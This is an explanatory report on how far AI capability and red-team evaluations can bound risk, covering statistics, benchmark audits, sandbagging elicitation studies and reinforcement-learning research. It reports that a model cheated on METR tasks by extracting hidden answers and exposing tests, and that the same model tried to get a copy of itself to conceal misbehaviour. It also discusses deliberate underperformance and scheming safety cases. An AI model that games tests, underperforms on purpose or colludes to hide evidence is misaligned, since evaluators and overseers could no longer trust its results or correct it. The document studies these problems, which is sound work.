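Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this statistical reasoning to red-team evaluations, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would. A model with a 1 percent rate of harmful output has less than a 5 percent chance of producing none across 299 prompts, and seven of the eight published test suites in the paper are at least that large. Meeting the same standard for a rate of 0.1 percent takes 2,995 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the largest suite, and a rate of 0.01 percent takes close to 30,000. Clean results are thus quite good evidence about common behaviour but poor evidence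 about rare behaviour, which may well include the worst harms.

These figures assume independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails one will tend to fail the others. Kaur gives a standard correction. If prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of trials falls by a factor of 1.9, so fifty trials count as about 26 and the upper bound rises from 5.8 to roughly 11 percent. Kaur calls this adjustment rough because the exact bound assumes a whole number of independent trials.

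The biggest limitation is that the 5.8 percent is an upper bound on s(z), the success rate of the testers' method, and not on C. A larger benchmark would only make the estimate of s(z) more precise. If the testers ran 50,000 trials without a success, they could lower the bound on s(z) to about 0.006 percent, but they would still have learned almost nothing about the model after fine-tuning.

### What a failed test does to the odds

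A model's failure on a test can still be evidence about C. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a model that somebody could make dangerous would fail the same test.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a certain kind of attacker could make 30 out of 100 models dangerous. Three of those 30 succeed at the test task zero-shot, and none of the 70 harmless models do. If a model from this group fails the test, the chance that it could become dangerous drops from 30 percent to about 28 percent, because 27 of the 97 models that fail could become dangerous.

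A thorough test, with fine-tuning, tools and several weeks of expert work, might identify 24 of the 30 models that could become dangerous. That leaves 76 models that the test doesn't flag, including six that could become dangerous, so the chance that an unflagged model could become dangerous drops to about 8 percent.

| Test | Succeeds with models that could become dangerous | Succeeds with harmless models | Chance of danger after a failed test |
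|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30% |
| Zero-shot | 10% | 0% | 28% |
| Thorough | 80% | 0% | 8% |
| Thorough, but with a task that is too easy | 90% | 85% | 22% |

This example applies Bayes' rule using whole numbers. After a test, the odds that a model could become dangerous equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the result if the model could become dangerous, divided by the probability of the result if it couldn't. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. Here, the ratio is 0.9 for a failed zero-shot test and 0.2 for a failed thorough test.

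The last row uses a pair of rates from Kaur, which are illustrative, not measured. The testers bring out the target behaviour in nearly every model, including harmless ones, so they learn less from a failure than their high success rate would suggest. This can happen if the test task is much easier than the harm it is meant to represent. Kaur concludes that a test should be judged by how well it separates dangerous models from harmless ones, not by the attack's success rate.

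To estimate how often a test catches a dangerous model, testers need to run it on a model they know has the ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their methods succeed on them. Without that figure, an outsider can't tell whether a failed test is more like the second row of the table or the third.

Repeating a thorough test helps only if the new trial is independent of the first. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial. Kaur counts a second trial only if the test restarts from scratch with different testers or a different random starting point.

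Even the thorough test in the example might not justify a release. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as needlessly delaying a harmless one. To minimise expected harm, the usual rule, the developer should release only if the probability of danger is below about 1 percent. For a negative result to lower that probability from 30 percent to 1 percent, the test would have to catch about 98 percent of the models that could become dangerous. A developer who starts from a lower probability, perhaps because the model is small and similar ones have been harmless, can rely on a test that catches far fewer.

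### Scores that overstate ability

A score that is too high can cause harm. A developer who believes it may withhold a model for no reason, or may conclude that an older model with a dangerous-looking score did no damage and raise the threshold for the next one. Inflated scores get less attention than scores that are too low, perhaps because they look like errors on the side of caution.

SWE-bench Verified, a well-documented case, has 500 problems from 12 public software projects. For each one, the model has to write a code change that passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of the benchmark and advised developers to stop publishing scores on it.

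The audit found some errors that make scores too low and others that make them too high. OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. At least 59.4 percent had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one problem, the hidden tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed and the score came out too low.

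GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting in training from the release notes of a later version of the software. Such contamination makes a score too high.

OpenAI then looked for contamination in models from three companies. It had GPT-5 question each model for up to 15 turns per problem, trying to elicit details that the model could only know from training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. A contamination check on GPT-2 in 2019 had found only small effects, but it looked for exact overlaps in a training set that the researchers could inspect.

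The 59.4 percent comes to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If none of them were solvable without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most about 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9. The 31 suspicious successes amount to about six percentage points. But OpenAI did not publish a corrected score for any model, and contamination may also have helped on problems that were solvable anyway. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the scores were unreliable, but only weak evidence of the size or even the direction of the error. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

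A contaminated score is still a lower bound on success at those 500 problems, but not on success at new ones, which is what people want to know.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit found that about 30 percent of the 731 public problems were broken. Most of the flaws would again make scores too low, but some of the tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. Human reviewers identified such weak tests as the main flaw in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and OpenAI's automated review did so in 4.1 percent.

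A model can also raise its score by cheating. METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) reported in June that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained code for exposing the hidden tests.

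METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts is close to what Harding and Sharadin recommend, since trying to steal the answer isn't trying to solve the problem. Their method is fairer to the model in principle, but METR found that it left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting estimate was nearly useless.

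The usual rule comes closest to giving a lower bound. It may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a way to cheat. A careful reader would still use the bottom of the interval, 5 hours, rather than 11.3. The figure of more than 270 hours is not a lower bound on programming ability. It does reflect some skill at getting around restrictions on a computer system, which is relevant to hacking risks, but METR didn't design its tasks to measure that skill.

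METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this mostly on scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, rather than on the three figures. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

### Can any test give an upper bound?

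Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do, because testers have no principled way of knowing whether they have elicited its best performance. New scaffolding or further training may let a model succeed at tasks it failed before. They cite a hacking benchmark on which better scaffolding raised the same model's score many times over. A model can also learn from its prompt, so a model with most of the skills for a harmful task might learn the rest from a document an attacker supplies.

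*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay by Clymer for the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, is more optimistic. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure for finding an upper bound on the harm a particular model would do in a particular deployment. A test team stands in for the attackers. If the team is more capable than the attackers, they will probably also fail at anything the team fails to do. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is likely to be larger and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model.

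The two positions are largely compatible because they concern different actors. The test team's best result is a lower bound on what a richer or later actor could get from the weights, and it can also be an upper bound on what a weaker actor will get from them now. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. They write that evaluations could assess the risk of misuse if the testers were better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities, but they think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss some. They are also more worried about governments, whose abilities are secret and hard to match, than Clymer's example suggests.

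Clymer's comparison of labour and skill is harder to apply when there are many potential attackers. If each of 5,000 outsiders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a trick, somebody will almost certainly find it. A team of 100 experts, each ten times as likely as an outsider to find it, has only a 63 percent chance. The team has to be better than the whole group of outsiders, which for a popular service includes many curious people who mean no harm but publish what they discover.

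Redwood Research's partial answer is that developers should repeat the test as methods improve, because the bound holds only while the deployment is stationary, meaning that the model and its surroundings don't change. When outsiders publish a new trick, the test team can use it too. Until the team retests, though, the old bound is wrong and nobody at the company knows it. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can respond after the new test. Clymer doesn't think the method works for open weights, since no test team can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. Barnett and Thiergart reach the same conclusion on the grounds that publishing or losing the weights takes away the testers' advantage.

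Clymer's argument is therefore stronger for a model on secure servers facing a named group of attackers with modest capabilities, provided "upper bound" means a well-supported judgement and not a proof. A good test team can deliver a result like the 8 percent in the Bayes example. Barnett and Thiergart's pessimism seems justified when the attackers are governments or the model's weights are public.

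The hardest case for both is a model that deliberately underperforms during the test. Outperforming human attackers does not help if the model later does something that no human got it to do. Clymer did not believe that the models of the time could deliberately underperform on selected tasks. By June 2026, METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment, and that OpenAI had seen it try to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Both behaviours make Clymer's assumption harder to rely on, although neither is deliberate underperformance.

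Fine-tuning a model on the task may remove the underperformance, and Clymer thinks it often would. But fine-tuning can fail for ordinary reasons. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did, so training the agents to imitate the experts might make them worse. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can write training examples for a skill that no human has.

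Google DeepMind faced this problem when it argued, in a formal safety case, that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. External reviewers countered in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the company had not shown that the model was trying its best, that the tests of whether it understood its own situation were narrow, and that the tests of stealth overlapped more than their number suggested. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, they argued that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment. They wrote the counter-argument to find weak points in the safety case, so it isn't evidence that the model could scheme.

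## How much ability a low score can hide

Testers need models whose abilities are already known so that they can check their methods. Researchers have made such models by deliberately hiding an ability, and have then tried to recover it. They have also trained ordinary models on a task and compared the scores before and after. In both kinds of experiment, a low first score has often hidden a lot of ability. In some experiments, though, much of the apparent gain came from a first test that failed to count correct answers.

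### Abilities hidden behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, each model imitated a much weaker one. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so anyone who raises the score without the password can measure how much of the hidden ability they have recovered. The locked models stand in partly for a future model that might deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

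The main experiments covered four tasks:

- writing programs, with 3,837 problems that GPT-4 could solve;
- solving 12,500 mathematics problems from a standard collection called MATH;
- explaining what is wrong with a faulty piece of code;
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and on the first three tasks they imitated a model with 1 billion. Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned them on good answers, without using the password. On the tasks that need a long answer, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have brought out an ability it already had.

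Recovering the hidden performance on MMLU took a few hundred fine-tuning examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. On code explanations, the fine-tuned models improved quickly but never reached the level they had with the password, probably because they couldn't imitate the reference explanations closely.

Fine-tuning could unlock abilities that the examples didn't cover. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on one group of subjects often unlocked groups that had a different password. This helps testers, who may have no good examples of the most dangerous version of a task. However, examples from a subject outside the locked set had little effect.

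The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, they did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their real level, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used answers from an earlier Claude model as examples to elicit dangerous abilities. A developer testing its most capable model may have no better examples to train it on.

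If testers have no good examples but can recognise a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning, in which training makes rewarded answers more likely. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability on programs and code explanations. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model, which solved so few problems that there was little to reward. When the locked model produced random tokens instead, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

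Greenblatt and colleagues did not compare fine-tuning with clever prompting. They had not tried to protect their models against unusual prompts, so they would have learned little about how prompting works on better-hidden abilities.

### Models that are harder to unlock

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting on password-locked models and on circuit-broken models, in which extra training disrupts the model's internal activity to make the hidden ability harder to recover. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) summarise the results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. Prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on coding tasks. A third method, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore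 recommended fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues found that a different version of the third method works. They compared the model's internal activity when it answers properly with its activity when it doesn't, then set the part that differs to the value it has when the model answers properly. The earlier method had only pushed it in that direction. They tested this on multiple-choice questions with eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It recovered 94 to 101 percent of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, and on every model it did about as well as fine-tuning. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the difference in activity.

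On the original models from *The Elicitation Game*, the method recovered 99 and 94 percent of the difference for two versions of Mistral, but only 44 percent for a version of Google's Gemma. It failed on circuit-broken models. The method also has to copy from either a setting in which the model performs well or good answers run through the model, so a tester who has neither can't use it to discover an ability that nobody suspects.

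*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports a weaker result for fine-tuning. It compares methods on Mistral models of the same two kinds. Base models have only had pretraining, while instruct models have also learned to follow instructions. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer for it, and the five-shot prompt contains five solved examples. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

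| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five-shot prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning (low-rank adaptation) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning (all weights) | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

On the password-locked models, both prompting methods beat both fine-tuning methods. On the circuit-broken base model, the two prompting methods differed by 34 points, and fine-tuning almost matched the better one. Fine-tuning did best only on the circuit-broken instruct model. Its results also varied a lot between runs, so the training setup may partly explain its weak performance. Le and colleagues found fine-tuning highly reliable on similar models.

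Fine-tuning is still probably the better default, especially for tasks with long answers, but it can fail to bring out an ability that a prompt with five solved examples would reveal. A tester who tries only one method can therefore miss most of a model's hidden ability.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero before and after training

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 15.6 percent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Nobody had hidden an ability in the model. After reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 77.9 percent on single attempts. Early accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications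 for Generative AI* (2025), gave the score after training as 71.0 percent.

The preprint of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains the training. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked each final answer against the known solution. The program also gave a reward, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward r with the others for the same question:

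advantage = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question.

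The training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and about 5.3 million answers in total. Over that time, the model wrote increasingly long solutions and began to check its own work. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and the scores jumped. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached 86.7 percent when the researchers had it answer each question several times and took the most common answer.

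Few organisations could afford to generate 5.3 million long answers with a model of this size, so the 62-point rise is much stronger evidence of what a well-resourced actor could get from the weights than of what an ordinary user could.

Training gives a higher score, but that score is still a lower bound, because it also depends on the training method. An intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1, trained on a small set of curated examples, followed instructions better than DeepSeek-R1-Zero but scored only 59.0 percent on AIME. The finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent. A tester who stopped at the intermediate version would have underestimated the model's ability by about 20 points.

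### Many attempts instead of one

The base model had solved some AIME problems before any of this training. To find out whether reinforcement learning gave it new abilities or made its rare successes more frequent, researchers let the untrained model try each problem many times. They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

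pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time will usually look unable to solve it on a single attempt, but it has about a 73 percent chance (1 − 0.98^64) of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts.

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are correct, the usual estimate is

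1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k attempts that contain no success. With 4 successes in 200 attempts, the estimate for 64 attempts is 79 percent. Putting 4/200 into the simple formula gives 73 percent, which is too low on average, because an unlucky count pulls the simple formula's result down more than a lucky count pushes it up.

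The 2 percent in this example is the success rate on one problem. A benchmark score of 2 percent is an average over many problems, so very different models can get the same score. A model that solves each problem on 2 percent of attempts would score about 73 percent with 64 attempts per problem, while a model that always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the rest would still score 2 percent.

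With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Guessing is much less likely to work on coding problems, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

A high pass@k helps an attacker only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out quickly and can keep trying, at least if failed attempts don't raise an alarm, but someone trying to make a toxin may not be able to check 64 versions of the instructions.

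### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or reveals it

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, code and problems with images. It uses pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model's pass@128 was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's.

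Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time, and training raises the success rate on the first to 90 percent but lowers it on the second to zero. The average score on single attempts rises from 2 to 45 percent. With 64 attempts at each problem, however, the base model has a 73 percent chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model is almost certain to solve the first and cannot solve the second, for an average of 50 percent. Yue and colleagues think something like this happens in practice. In their training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

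They checked for lucky guesses by reading the base model's reasoning on the problems it solved least often. The model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on five of six from the much harder AIME. They also found that the base model gave a high probability to solutions written by the trained model, which suggests it might have written them itself, though they tested this on only two AIME problems.

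Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a base model more likely to give answers it could already reach, and does not teach it new ways of reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on a small scale. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved each one at least once in 64 attempts.

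If this conclusion is right, a developer could estimate what reinforcement learning would achieve by letting the model try each task a few hundred times, which would take much less compute than training. The result would not be an upper bound on latent capability, although Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as an upper bound on what reinforcement learning can achieve. They found that distillation, which means fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. Anyone with the weights and access to a stronger model can do this.

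Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute what the falling curves mean. A model that solves a training problem once in eight attempts would almost certainly solve it in 256, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256. But it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries and make it fail on other problems. This happened in one training run between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, when the single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

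The total number of problems a model solves can fall even if it learns to solve some new ones. Chen and colleagues found that training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but more problems went from solved to unsolved. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

The second result is better evidence. A base model that solves a problem 0.3 percent of the time will fail 256 times in a row nearly half the time, so some of the "new" successes were probably on problems the base model could already solve occasionally but that the first count had missed.

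NVIDIA researchers offered another reply with ProRL, a method that continues reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL widened the range of problems the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar kinds of problem, but plateaued on others.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, several of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested its released models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. They counted the questions that each version solved at least once:

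| Outcome for the second ProRL model | Questions |
|---|---|
| Solved before and after the training | 2,388 |
| Solved only after it | 48 |
| Solved only before it | 175 |
| Not solved by either version | 793 |

The 48 newly solved questions support ProRL's claim that it can extend a model's range, and on three kinds of puzzle the first ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts reported. But the model lost more than three questions for each one it gained. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it had less left to discover than a freshly pretrained model would.

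These counts can understate how much reinforcement learning matters for risk. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the share of questions solved on a single attempt from 12 to 96 percent. With 2,048 attempts, the model solved every question both before and after training, so by the pass@k standard the training added nothing. But most users won't make that many attempts, and many tasks allow only one.

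Experiments with small artificial tasks suggest that reinforcement learning can add new ability when a model already has the separate skills a task needs. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that had first learned those skills learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. The version from before reinforcement learning did not catch up even with 512 attempts. A model without a good enough grasp of the skills gained only reliability, and its earlier version caught up by 32 attempts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone could not restore skills that the researchers had left out.

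Having the separate skills isn't always enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the model could solve the individual problems, but reinforcement learning didn't improve its performance on chains of them unless earlier fine-tuning had included some short chains.

Studies of the models' internal activity have not settled the matter either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity linked to reasoning that are undetectable early in reinforcement learning and clear by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that the training changed which answers the model gave, but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors. The two studies measured different things, so both findings could be true.

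Yue and colleagues seem right about most of the training they examined, but wrong if they mean that reinforcement learning can never add an ability. The starting model makes a large difference. Wu and colleagues remark that the same training seems unlikely to bring out advanced reasoning in GPT-2. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time will get at least one of 16 attempts right about 28 percent of the time, which gives the algorithm something to reinforce. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost never get one of the 16 right.

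### Rewards that carry no information

Some models improve even when they are trained with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the best-known case, which involves Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training with random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

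A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so it can't teach a model mathematics. Most of the gain that people had credited to learning from correct answers therefore didn't require them. Training with random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse.

*Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations. The first is that a detail of the training algorithm strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of code happens to work well. The second is contamination, meaning that Qwen saw the test problems during training. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. The third is that stronger models benefit more, whichever family they belong to.

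The contamination figures are strong evidence, and the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the MATH-500 result and found gains for the Qwen base model but little or no benefit for Llama. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems were not contaminated, because none of the collections they came from appears in Qwen's list of training sources. This is weaker evidence than directly testing whether the model had memorized the problems.

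Contamination may not explain everything. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models on meaningless strings of random tokens and rewarded their answers at random, so the input contained no real problem to remember. In OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, the outcome depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper attributes this to the instruction bringing out useful habits, which some of the random updates then strengthen. It proposes using such training to measure a model's dormant ability.

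If training with random rewards raises a model's score by 21 points, the score before training was probably a poor measure of what the model could do. The later score is also unreliable if the model has memorized the test.

### First scores that were too low

Part of the gain in such experiments comes from how researchers score the answers. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each, where each pair had a model from before reinforcement learning on mathematics and one from after. The usual scoring programs look first for a final answer inside a box that the model is supposed to write. In one example, a base model ended with the correct option in a plain sentence, and a program that read only boxes marked it wrong. The trained model put the same answer in a box, and the program marked it correct.

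When scored by that program, one model's accuracy on 500 science questions rose by 30.6 points after training. Lyu then rescored the same outputs with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer in either place, and the gain was 9.8 points. Across three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, 82 percent of the reported gain came from the format. The figure was 77 percent when other language models, rather than a program, read a sample of the answers.

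But in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained differently, almost none of the gain came from the format. On ordinary mathematics problems, where both models already used the box, the programs that looked for a box showed almost no gain from format. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some of the programs to tests that the programs' makers had not used them for, so the 82 percent doesn't correct any published results.

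Other evidence suggests that published first scores have the same fault. A 2025 essay by Chandak and colleagues, which Lyu cites, compared the first scores in seven papers on reinforcement learning with the official scores of the same models. It argued that part of the reported gains came from tests that underestimated the models before this training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that two Qwen base models scored much worse when questions were put in the official chat format, as if a user were talking to an assistant. It concluded that these models' first scores were probably too low.

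Some of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 62-point rise could have a similar cause, since the training rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers. Formatting could account for most of the rise only if the base model was already solving a large share of AIME problems but presenting the answers incorrectly. The increasing length of the solutions and the jump after DeepSeek raised the length limit suggest that the model was also getting better at solving problems.

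A first score that misses correct answers is still a valid lower bound, but it is lower than it needs to be. The missed answers count toward the elicitation gap because an outsider can recover them by reading the output properly. The developer could have done the same before release with almost no effort. A comparison of scores before and after training that doesn't separate these answers from the rest of the gap overstates the effect of training and makes the untrained model look safer than it is.

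### From hidden abilities to natural ones

A developer deciding on a release doesn't know whether a model has a hidden ability, or why it might be hidden. In a password-locked model, the hidden ability is easy to bring out. The model learned in a single round of training to answer well with the password and poorly without it, so a simple rule may be all that hides the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden for other reasons may depend on context in more complicated ways and be less prominent in the model, so a few examples might not bring them out.

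They tested part of this concern with tiny models that learned to apply simple functions to numbers. Some were locked from the beginning of training, and others only after they had learned the task. The first group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still only a few. This suggests that the one-example recoveries are somewhat optimistic, but results from models with 18 million parameters on a toy task can't show by how much.

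Results may not transfer from one kind of hiding to another. Le and colleagues found that the pattern of internal activity that unlocks one password-locked task also unlocks others. The pattern for models that were only instructed to answer wrongly was almost unrelated, and neither pattern worked in place of the other. A method that recovers 99 percent of an ability hidden by a password can therefore still miss an ability that is hard to reach for some other reason. When testers find no hidden ability in a model that nobody deliberately locked, their success rate on locked models is only a rough guide to how likely they were to find one if it existed.

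Experiments on natural models avoid the artificial lock, but they make it harder to tell whether a model already had an ability or gained it during the experiment. Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate the difference with translation. A prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator draws on what it already knows, while a prompt containing a French dictionary supplies part of the knowledge. Fine-tuning can do either. One example is unlikely to teach a model to program, but thousands of solutions from a stronger model can teach it new methods.

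For a release decision, how much the training cost, what data it needed, and how well the model did the harmful task afterward matter more than whether the training taught the ability or revealed it.

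## Repeat tests of the same models with better methods

Sometimes a team reports that a model does badly at a task, and a later team gets a much higher score without a new pretraining run. Such cases show how large the elicitation gap can be in models that nobody has deliberately locked. But besides changing the method, the second team often uses a different model, repairs or drops some tasks, or allows more attempts, and any of these can raise the score.

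### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test may represent very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into a common unit. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C gets a higher score when someone adds a new method. They estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the method would need for the same score. Then

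compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that, on that test, the method helped as much as five times the training compute would have.

One example concerns GPT-3 models and school mathematics problems. Researchers fine-tuned a copy of a model with about 6 billion parameters to judge solutions, had the original write 100 solutions to each problem, and submitted the one with the best rating. The small model then beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned only to answer the same problems. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. The exact figure is unknown because the small model overtook the large one instead of matching it. Training the judge took about 0.05 percent of the original compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before, and the two models had very different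 compute budgets per answer.

For some methods, Davidson and colleagues had to estimate C′ from a trend. A better way of training the judge raised one mathematics score by 8 points, and on the same test 200 times more training compute had added 20 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much compute. This assumption can fail badly. For one combination of methods, it gave a gain equivalent to 1.2 million times as much compute, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of the estimates in that group were implausibly high.

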